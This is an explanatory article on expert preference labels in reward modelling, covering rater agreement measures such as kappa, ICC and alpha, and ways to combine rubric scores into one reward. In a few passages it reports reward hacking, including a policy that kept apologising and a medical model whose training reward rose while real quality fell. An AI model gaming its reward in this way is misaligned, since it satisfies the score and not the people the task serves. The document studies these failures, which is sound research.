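# Expert preference labels in reward modelling: how far raters agree and whether their preferences carry over to general users

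## What is an expert preference label, and how does a reward model use it?

An expert preference label is a judgment of an AI model's output by someone with training or professional standing in the subject, such as a physician who compares two answers to a medical question. Developers collect these labels in bulk and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a score to any output. They then train the original model further to produce outputs with higher scores. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

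Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Two versions of the chatbot each write an answer. Answer A says in four plain sentences that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and that the patient should call whoever prescribed the warfarin before taking any ibuprofen. Answer B is longer and warmer, with neat headings, and says an occasional tablet with food should be fine. A physician reads both answers without knowing which version wrote each one.

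The physician's next step depends on the form she is given. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) describes MOOVE, a clinician-led platform where clinicians pick the better answer and also score each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, such as accuracy and harmlessness. The platform defines −2 as dangerous or materially misleading, −1 as potentially misleading or missing something key, 0 as mixed, +1 as generally good with minor issues, and +2 as strong. The physician might give answer A +2 for harmlessness and 0 for clarity, give answer B −2 for harmlessness and +2 for clarity, and choose A.

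A rating is the score an expert gives a response on a rating scale. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points or weights attached. When an expert chooses response A over response B for the same prompt, the two responses and her choice form a preference pair. The rater pool is the group of people whose judgments went into the dataset.

### From a choice to a number

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's request. Second, the developer collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them. Third, the developer optimises the language model against the reward model.

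The reward model is usually a language model too, with one small layer added at the end that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring things on the basis of head-to-head comparisons. Write rA for the reward of answer A and rB for the reward of answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that the physician chooses A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. She chose A, so a training step adjusts the reward model to widen the gap a little. If she had chosen B, the step would have pushed the scores the other way, and the adjustment would have been nearly three times as strong because the reward model had given that choice a probability of only 0.27.

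The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give a probability of 0.73, so a reward, unlike a mark out of ten, means nothing by itself.

This calculation doesn't use the physician's −2 for harmlessness. Some raters record how much better one answer is on a graded scale (an early one from Anthropic had eight points), but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the same subject, that almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training and stores any ratings separately. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a test of clinical decision-making, is one exception. Six medical experts scored 500 multiple-choice questions on five criteria, and the researchers trained a reward model with five outputs, one for each criterion. That model then rated the remaining 15,500 questions, or 31 for every one that an expert had read. Reward models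 are attractive in general because they extend a small amount of expensive human judgment to many more items.

In the last step, the chatbot (called the "policy" in the literature) writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No physician reads these answers during training. Small errors matter because the policy will tend to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates.

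Some reward model errors are harmless. In a trivial case from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the reward is too high by the same amount everywhere, so it ranks outputs exactly as the true reward would. The damage comes from errors on outputs that training favours. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), if a bad output gets a higher reward than the best one, maximising the reward can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises but quality does not improve. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, the policy kept apologising, and training collapsed.

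Usually the decline is less obvious. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) follows a medical model through 600 training steps. An independent score of its answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by the end, while the training reward kept climbing to 72%. That reward came from a rubric rather than a learned reward model, but researchers had already found the same pattern with learned reward models. In the warfarin case, if the raters slightly favoured warmth and headings, training could produce a chatbot whose answers have a great deal of both.

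### Why developers turned to specialists

RLHF began without expert raters. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces it to work on games and robotics in 2017, a 2018 proposal to capture human preferences in dedicated reward models, and a 2020 project on summarising text. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, which followed in 2022, contractors ranked answers using pages of instructions about what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless.

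General raters can judge well enough which of two summaries reads better, but they judge answers about the blood thinner warfarin poorly. They can tell that one answer is friendlier but may not know that it is wrong.

On the website MedArena, clinicians put their own questions to two models and vote on the answers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinician who rejected an answer about a microscope image because it described a balloon-shaped inclusion in the cell. The image showed a flame-shaped neurofibrillary tangle, which is characteristic of Alzheimer's disease. Both answers would have looked equally learned to most people. Non-experts can miss errors in law and programming too, since fluent text can contain an unenforceable clause or a security hole.

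Commercial pressure also pushed AI companies towards using experts. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that people in the industry had begun to worry more than a year earlier that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable to be much use. Software was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what makes work good. Mercor, one of the firms that recruit them, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

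The largest medical effort with public figures is OpenAI's. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, or roughly 2,700 each. OpenAI says it turns this feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria, and its executives say in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* that the physicians help to train the health features as well as evaluate them. Neither account explains how an individual physician's rating changes the model. This is normal for the industry. Lambert describes the link from preference data to model behaviour as largely unaudited, because companies keep the process closed.

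### Who counts as an expert

The word covers a surprisingly mixed group of people, even within medicine.

MedArena is stricter than most about who counts as an expert. American clinicians have to sign in through a professional network that confirms their licence or give a national provider number, which the site checks. Clinicians elsewhere also have to submit credentials, but nobody verifies them. Of the 357 users who had voted by November 2025, most were doctors, and the rest included physician assistants and nurse practitioners. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test for medical reward models, used only three experts, all registered general practitioners with four to five years of clinical experience. They trained on a written guideline and then judged answers on six qualities. The six experts behind *MedGUIDE* came from a medical school, a university biology department and a stem cell institute,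 so some of them may not treat patients.

*PrivMedChat* (2026) built the preference pairs for its reward model without asking experts to judge any replies. It automatically marked physicians' original replies to patients as "chosen" and used a small language model, instructed to behave like a non-expert, to write the "rejected" ones. This method is cheap and yields tens of thousands of pairs. But the labels record who wrote each reply, so a reward model could do well on these pairs just by learning to recognise how doctors write.

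Outside medicine, "expert" has meant graduates of writing programmes for fiction, PhD students for research, and crowdworkers whom a platform has screened for a degree. Commercial labelling can use the term even more loosely. 凤凰网 describes a former freelance journalist and content marketer whom Mercor recruited through a video interview with an AI. One assignment was to grade chatbot conversations for tone and instruction-following, and many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Being a professional writer may not make her an expert on what language learners need, and a dataset's description will rarely show whether labellers' expertise fits the task. When someone reports that "experts preferred" an output, it helps to know who they were and whether they were expert in that task.

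### Agreement, conversion and transfer

Even if the physician who chose answer A is well qualified and careful, her label can mislead in several ways. It helps to distinguish these because they have different remedies.

Another physician might have chosen B. Agreement is the extent to which different experts reach the same judgment about the same outputs. Physicians would probably agree often about warfarin and ibuprofen, but agreement looks harder to reach in mental health. Stanford HAI reports in *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) that three board-certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses and too often disagreed, typically because they had trained in different clinical frameworks. When experts disagree, the reward depends partly on which of them the developer hired.

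Even if every physician agreed, converting their preferences into a reward could still lose what they meant. The MOOVE data give an idea of how much can be lost, because the same clinicians both chose between answers and scored them. Elhassan and colleagues examined about 5,200 comparisons and found that in 46.0% of them, the clinician had rated the chosen answer no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one.

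That number is less bad than it sounds, because clinicians rated their chosen answer as less harmless in only 4.0% of comparisons, and nearly all the rest were ties. When two answers are equally safe, a clinician has to choose on some other ground. A reward model that learns only from choices then learns about that other ground and learns nothing directly about harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues class completeness as a surface feature, which is debatable, since an answer that leaves out the bleeding risk is both incomplete and dangerous. They were also studying evaluation and did not train a reward model on the votes. Clinicians on MedArena gave similar reasons for their choices, though only 153 of its 1,571 votes came with a reason. About a third of those 153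 cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy.

The patient might well have preferred B. Transfer is how well labels, or a reward model trained on them, predict the preferences of people outside the rater pool, who may be other experts, crowdworkers or the general public. Lambert lists whether labels that people produce at work carry over to end users as one of the field's open questions. A developer might care because users can far outnumber expert raters. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT, and the physicians who review its answers number in the hundreds.

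Expert labels can be sound even when general users don't share the preferences they record. If patients prefer the answer that could make them bleed, the developer should follow the physician's preference. It is much less clear that the developer should follow her preference when two answers are equally safe and differ only in tone or length. The same label records both kinds of judgment. Agreement among physicians doesn't settle whose preference to follow, since they could all prefer A while most patients prefer B.

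## How is agreement between raters measured?

Suppose two physicians read the same 100 chatbot answers about medicines and mark each one "safe" or "unsafe". If they give the same label to 80 answers, their raw agreement is 80%. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because two raters who share no standard will still match often if both use one label most of the time.

### Correcting for chance

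Suppose each physician calls 90 of the 100 answers safe. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "safe" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and "unsafe" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would have agreed on 82% of the answers by chance, slightly more than they actually did.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far two raters beat that baseline:

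kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement that chance would produce, calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the results. The denominator is the largest possible improvement on chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. For the two physicians, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. If each had called only half of the answers safe, Pe would have been 0.5 and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

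Kappa is negative here because the two physicians never agreed that an answer was unsafe. Each marked ten answers as unsafe, and they disagreed about 20, so their two sets of ten don't overlap. For a developer who wants a chatbot to stop giving unsafe answers, the kappa of −0.11 describes these labels much better than the 80% agreement does.

Kappa can be close to zero in real data even when raters almost always agree. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, asked two annotators to check 400 short situations that a language model had drafted for a test of chatbots. When asked whether the user's request was natural and answerable, one annotator said yes 397 times and the other 394 times, and they never said no to the same situation. Raw agreement was 97.75%, chance agreement was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010. The same annotators also judged whether a user's stored preference applied in each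 situation, which it did in about half of them by design. Raw agreement on that question was only 1.5 percentage points higher, at 99.25%, but kappa was 0.985.

With so few negative answers, a single item can also change kappa a lot. If the annotators had both given a negative answer on just one item, with the same totals, kappa would have been 0.21 instead of −0.010.

Statisticians have argued about this "kappa paradox" since at least 1990. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave nearly every summary of a legal issue 4 or 5 out of 5. The paper argues that kappa in such cases measures how rare disagreement is, not how serious it is. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they judged nearly everything correct. The researchers therefore added a version of kappa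 that adjusts for lopsided labels.

A popular substitute for kappa is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of all judgments that went to one label. For the two physicians, this gives a chance agreement of 0.18 instead of kappa's 0.82, and AC1 is 0.76. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites statisticians who warn that AC1 is not a corrected version of kappa, because it rests on a different model of chance.

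The choice between kappa and AC1 should probably depend on what the labels are for. If a developer only wants to confirm that most answers in a batch are fine, a low kappa can cause needless alarm. If the rare label is the reason for hiring experts, as it usually is for safety, an AC1 of 0.76 would hide a complete failure to agree on that label.

### Macro-F1 for met and not-met criteria

When physicians grade an answer against a rubric, they usually mark each criterion as met or not met. Medical studies often report agreement on these marks as macro-F1, following OpenAI's HealthBench, a test that scores health conversations against rubrics written by physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calculates it by treating one rater as the reference. Criteria that both raters mark as met count as true positives (TP), and those that both mark as not met count as true negatives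 (TN). The two kinds of mismatch count as false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

F1(met) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1(not met) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. *LiveMedBench* (2026) notes that either physician can be the reference, since swapping them only exchanges false positives and false negatives.

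Here are the two physicians' 100 safety labels under each measure, with "safe" in the place of "met":

| Measure | Each says "safe" 90% of the time | Each says "safe" 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Macro-F1 shows the failure on unsafe answers but, unlike kappa, it isn't corrected for chance. Two people flipping coins would score about 0.5, so a macro-F1 is easy to misread when reported beside a kappa. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a macro-F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512.

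Agreement scores also depend on whom a study compares. The same two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels, which came from settling their disagreements. Those labels presumably kept whatever the two had already agreed on, which would raise both scores. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* by comparing each of three physicians with a reference built from the other two, with a fourth physician settling splits. On 1,296 judgments, the physicians averaged 0.923 for raw agreement, 0.904 for macro-F1 and 0.810 for kappa. These scores still measure agreement with a small panel, which will tend to be higher than agreement with one colleague.

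### More raters and graded scales

Cohen's kappa is designed for two fixed raters who label all the same items, which is rare in commercial labelling. Fleiss' kappa allows three or more raters, and different people can label different items as long as each item gets the same number of labels. Each item's agreement is the share of rater pairs who gave it the same label. Three physicians who all say "safe" give 1, while a two-to-one split gives 1/3 because only one of the three pairs agrees. The average over all items is the observed agreement, Po. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is found by calculating each label's share of all the labels given, then squaring those shares and adding them up. The rest of the formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

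Neither kappa considers how far apart two ratings are. On the MOOVE platform's scale from −2 to +2, two clinicians disagree far more when one calls an answer dangerous and the other calls it strong than when they choose +1 and +2, but each case counts as one mismatch. Weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones, usually in proportion to the square of the distance between the ratings. *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had two graduate students with psychology-related training rate 522 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The students gave identical scores 74.2% of the time, and nearly all their other scores were one point apart. Their weighted kappa was 0.675.

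Krippendorff's alpha covers most of the remaining situations, including missing ratings and numbers of raters that vary from item to item:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole dataset, whatever items they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, for example as 0 or 1 for categories or as the squared difference for numerical scores. With two raters, plain categories and no missing data, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa, but it pools the raters' labels as Fleiss' kappa does. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case. For the two physicians, alpha also comes to about −0.11.

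### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, medical and psychological studies usually report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The version most relevant here starts from a simple model, which *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out. Each score is the sum of an overall average, the quality of the answer, the leniency of the rater and leftover error. Write V for the variance that each part contributes:

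ICC(2,1) = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(error))

In the intraclass correlation coefficient ICC(2,1), the 2 refers to a model that treats the raters as a random sample from a larger population, such as all psychiatrists, and the 1 means that the figure describes a single rater's scores. An ICC(2,1) of 0.27 means that 27% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from error.

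Because V(answers) is in the formula, the ICC depends on the answers as well as the raters. Suppose raters and error together contribute a variance of 0.5. If the answers range from terrible to excellent and contribute a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.67. If they all come from good chatbots and contribute only 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.17, even though the raters are just as careful. Alpha also falls when the answers vary less. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), alpha was slightly negative for four models whose scores stayed at the bottom of one scale throughout, even though the raters agreed most on those models. An ICC from one study is therefore a poor guide to agreement in another study whose answers were more or less varied.

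Averaging several raters helps because their errors partly cancel. If k raters score every answer, the variance from raters and error falls to 1/k of its former size, while the variance between answers stays the same:

ICC(2,k) = V(answers) / (V(answers) + (V(raters) + V(error)) / k)

Now set the total variance of a single rater's scores to 1. V(answers) is then the single-rater ICC, and the other two variances add up to 1 − ICC. Substitute both, multiply the top and bottom by k, and the result is the Spearman-Brown rule:

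ICC(2,k) = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of three psychiatrists, reports a pooled ICC(2,1) of 0.269. From that value, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525, for the average of three raters, which matches the study's own figure. By the same formula, eight such psychiatrists would reach 0.746, so a developer who wanted to pass 0.75 would need nine.

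The rule implies that the average of nine ratings would be fairly stable, in that nine other psychiatrists from the same population would produce a similar average. But it's possible that none of the nine would endorse that average, so paying for more raters doesn't necessarily resolve the disagreement between them.

### Agreement on scores and agreement on order

Suppose one physician gives four answers scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a colleague who is always one point stricter gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. They never give an answer the same score, and Cohen's kappa is −0.23. ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement, is 0.77. The consistency ICC, which leaves V(raters) out of the denominator, is at its maximum of 1. The physicians also prefer the same answer in all six possible pairs.

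Only the order of the two answers matters for pairwise training, because the label records only which answer won. If the same physician scored both answers, her strictness cancels out. But if a developer builds a pair from one physician's score for answer A and another's score for answer B, the answer scored by the more lenient physician has an advantage. Strictness can also erase a preference at the bottom of a scale, because a rater who would give one answer 1 and the other 0 has to record a tie if the scale starts at 1.

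Absolute agreement matters when a reward model learns to predict the scores themselves (regression). If the lenient physician scores half of the training answers and the strict one scores the other half, the reward model has to fit a one-point gap unrelated to the answers. If both score everything, their averages shift by half a point and the ranking stays the same. But a rule such as "discard anything below 3" would then remove different answers depending on who was on the panel. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for psychologists, who can often ignore such shifts when they rank faces but not when they select those above a fixed score.

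It is useful to calculate both kinds of ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, conclude that a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic differences between raters. The gap was large in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which compared language models acting as judges with human experts on empathy and helpfulness. Consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 and absolute agreement from 0.29 to 0.74. Many of those judges would score poorly but might rank tolerably well, although the confidence intervals are so wide that even this is uncertain.

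A high consistency ICC doesn't guarantee that raters agree on pairs, especially when the two answers are close in quality, so it is safer to measure agreement on pairs directly. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students in computer science scored chatbot answers from 1 to 5, with two students scoring each answer. Weighted kappa was 0.48 on the scores but fell to 0.38 when the researchers converted each student's scores into preferences between two answers. The drop is unsurprising because a preference depends on the difference between two scores and is affected by the error in both.

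These figures also depend on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the converted preferences matched 54% of the time if "no preference" counted as a separate choice, and 86% if it counted as compatible with any choice. Reporting reversals separately is clearer, as Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They rebuilt their preference pairs from other judges' labels and found that 91.7% kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. These judges were language models, but the method would work equally well with lawyers.

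Chance agreement on pairs also depends on how a researcher labels the options. Suppose two raters each prefer a new model to an old one 90% of the time and agree on 80% of pairs. If the labels are "new" and "old", kappa is −0.11, as with the safety labels. If the labels are "left" and "right" and the answers appear in random positions, each rater uses both labels about equally and kappa is about 0.6. Both values are correct, but the lower one shows that the raters agree no more often than their shared preference for the new model would produce by chance. A reward model trained on their labels could learn little more than how to recognise the new model's style.

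### Cut-offs

Researchers usually translate these coefficients into words with one of four sets of cut-offs:

| Convention | Usual measure | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Fair above 0.20, moderate above 0.40, substantial above 0.60, almost perfect above 0.80 |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Poor below 0.40, fair to 0.59, good to 0.74, excellent from 0.75 |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Poor below 0.50, moderate to 0.75, good to 0.90, excellent above that |
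| Krippendorff | Alpha | Reliable from 0.800, tentative conclusions from 0.667, unreliable below that |

The cut-offs for interpreting agreement coefficients are conventions, and they conflict. Cicchetti rates an ICC of 0.45 as fair, while Koo and Li rate it as poor. Landis and Koch call a coefficient of 0.65 substantial, but Krippendorff considers it too low for even tentative conclusions. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) gives 0.75 as the usual minimum ICC for informing clinical decisions. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that the Landis and Koch bands, which come from behavioural science, have no special authority in AI evaluation.

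Caban surveyed 55 AI papers, mostly about evaluating agents, and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance and another five reported only raw agreement. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different failures, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. One of the five was the InstructGPT paper, whose contractors agreed with one another 72–77% of the time. If they saw the answers in random order and ties were rare, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.44 to 0.54. Landis and Koch's scale classes this as moderate agreement. It is too low under Krippendorff's standard to draw any conclusions from the labels, yet OpenAI trained a successful reward model on them.

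## How do ratings on several criteria become one reward?

Suppose a clinician rates two chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, safety and empathy. Training requires a single score for each answer, or at least a judgment of which is better, so somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts.

| | Accuracy | Safety | Empathy | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
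| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 3.4 |

With equal weights, B wins by a point, but if accuracy counts for 60%, A wins. When safety and empathy share the remaining weight equally, the winner changes at an accuracy weight of 3/7, or about 0.43. Two developers who weight the criteria differently could therefore buy identical ratings from the same clinician and train their reward models on opposite labels.

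### Adding up the ratings

The simplest method is to add up each answer's ratings, label the answer with the higher total as preferred, and train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the resulting pairs. These pairs record only which answer was preferred, so the reward model isn't trained on the ratings themselves. Preference pairs can also be made without ratings, for example by counting a designer's edited draft as better than the original.

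Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, used this method to build PsyCoPref, a counselling dataset. They collected 26,483 messages in which people describe a problem to a counsellor, and four language models drawn at random from a pool of 20 answered each one. Every answer received a score from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including empathy, clarity, safety and support for the client's autonomy. The researchers averaged the seven scores with equal weights and kept two answers as a training pair only if their averages differed by at least 1. This rule would exclude a pair like answers A and B above, whose averages are 3.33 and 3.67.

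GPT-4o, rather than therapists, gave all the scores behind PsyCoPref's labels. Co-authors who specialise in social work and psychiatry helped write the seven principles. The team then hired two psychotherapists through the freelance site Upwork to compare the answers in 200 of the finished pairs. The two agreed with each other on 174 pairs, and with GPT-4o's labels on 184 and 170 pairs respectively. They also judged and scored answers from the chatbot the team later trained, but those ratings were not used to build the dataset.

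An average match of 88.5% with the therapists is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. A gap of 1 between two averages means a difference of seven points in total, so the answers in these pairs usually differed a lot. The reward models trained on PsyCoPref picked GPT-4o's preferred answer in about 98% of test pairs. The therapists disagreed with GPT-4o more often than the reward models did, so the 98% probably reflects how well the models learned GPT-4o's preferences, including some that therapists don't share.

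Zhang and colleagues concede that the weights should ideally depend on the case. For a client in immediate danger, safety should presumably count for far more than encouraging self-exploration, but averaging seven scores doesn't allow for that.

### Why equal weights can be unequal

Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the total score. If raters give nearly every answer 4 or 5 for safety but use the whole scale for empathy, empathy scores will decide most comparisons. A criterion's influence on the total is roughly its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for safety scores and 1.2 for empathy scores, safety needs four times the weight to have the same influence.

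A developer can correct for this by dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation. But if most answers really are about equally safe, the division will magnify small and possibly accidental differences between them.

Ratings on different criteria can also correlate because the rater has formed one overall impression. A rater who likes an answer's tone may rate it higher for accuracy too, which psychologists call the halo effect. Extra criteria then add little information. If k ratings all correlate with one another at ρ, their average is as noisy as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) unrelated ratings. For five criteria that correlate at 0.8, this is about 1.2 unrelated ratings. Raising the weight on accuracy won't help much if the accuracy score mostly reflects how much the rater liked the tone.

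Ratings on different criteria can correlate highly without a halo effect, since someone who knows a subject well may write answers that are both accurate and clear. Collecting each rating separately is one precaution against the effect. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers on one principle at a time, and Franzone and colleagues made a separate call to their judge model for each quality of a legal answer. This prevents one score from directly influencing the next, but the judge could still form the same overall impression each time.

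### Predicting each rating

Instead of turning ratings into pairs, a developer can train a reward model to predict the ratings themselves. The reward model has one output for each criterion, and training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The reward is then a weighted sum of the outputs:

reward = w1 × accuracy + w2 × safety + w3 × empathy

This keeps the weights out of the labels, so the developer can change the weights later without retraining the reward model or paying the raters again.

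The weights can be fixed in advance or learned from cases where raters also made an overall choice. To learn them, the developer puts the weighted sum of the ratings into the Bradley-Terry formula. If response A leads response B by 2 points on accuracy but trails by 1 on safety and 2 on empathy, each time a clinician chooses A over B, training raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the other two. Learned weights reflect what raters chose, which may differ from what they would defend. For example, the clinicians on MOOVE often based their choices on something other than safety, so the weight on safety learned from those choices might be very small.

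*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same answers. Annotators working through Scale AI rated answers to general prompts on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They also chose between two answers and recorded whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known winners.

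| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, using only which answer won | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, using the strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley-Terry with strength | 93.7 |

The version that uses preference strength multiplies the standard Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, so one "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs. This version and helpfulness regression performed about equally, since the 0.3-point gap between them is too small to mean much on about 3,000 items. Combining the two did better than either alone, and a further adjustment to the model's parameters raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

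The four extra ratings didn't improve the score. They make a reward easier to interpret, since a developer can see that an answer scored high on verbosity and low on correctness, but somebody has to decide whether verbosity should count for or against an answer. The prompts were general, and extra criteria might be more useful in medicine, where a general rater could judge an answer "helpful" without noticing a dangerous dose.

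Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that Bradley-Terry training worked less well on pairs derived from ratings than on direct choices. Two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even if one is preferable. When annotators had given two answers the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, and adding up ratings loses these preferences.

### Combining several raters

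When several people rate the same answers, the order of the calculation can change the winner. Suppose three raters give A and B these totals:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 9 | 5 | A |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 7 | B |
| Rater 3 | 6 | 7 | B |
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.3 | |

A wins if the developer averages the raters' totals first, but B wins by two to one if the developer first converts each rater's totals into a vote. Averaging lets one rater with a strong opinion outweigh two with weak ones. This is desirable if rater 1 has noticed a dangerous error in B that the others missed, but not if she just uses more of the scale than they do.

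Per-rater normalisation is meant to remove differences in how people use a scale. The developer subtracts each rater's average from her scores and divides by her standard deviation. When a rater scores both answers, her strictness already cancels out in the gap between them, so only the division matters here. If the standard deviation is 4 for rater 1's totals and 1 for each of the other raters', the gaps of +4, −1 and −1 become +1, −1 and −1, and B wins on the mean too.

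Normalisation assumes that the raters saw a similar mix of answers. A rater who was given the worst ones should have a low average, and subtracting it would make the answers she rated look better than they are. If the dangerous error was real, normalisation would also weaken rater 1's warning about it.

Wang and colleagues collected three to five preferences for most pairs, on a scale from −3 to +3 with no option for a tie. They averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result. They dropped a pair if those three were more than two points apart or if the rounded average was 0. For example, if two annotators slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second, the scores are −1, −1 and +1. The average rounds to 0, so they would drop the pair, although a majority vote would have kept it.

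Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.878 after this filtering, which removed much of the disagreement. The increase therefore doesn't show that the annotators improved. The higher figure describes the cleaned dataset and can't be used to estimate how often a new annotator would agree.

### Scoring a checklist

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a reward for training. A language model acting as judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

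reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

They sorted criteria into four categories and set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are common mistakes to avoid. For the patient who takes warfarin and asks about ibuprofen, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
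|---|---|---|---|
| Says the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the patient to call the prescriber first | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses clear headings | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids calling an occasional tablet safe | 0.9 | Met | Not met |

The weights add up to 2.9, so answer A gets 2.6/2.9, or 0.90, and answer B gets 0.3/2.9, or 0.10.

Gunjal and colleagues use the term explicit aggregation for scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores with fixed weights. In their implicit version, a judge model gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric. This removes the need to choose numerical weights, but it also hides how the judge weighed the criteria. The implicit version did best overall, with HealthBench scores up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on a plain 1–10 rating without a rubric. They found that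 fixed weights gave more control but could be brittle. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the results, so the evaluation may have favoured the kinds of answers it tends to score highly.

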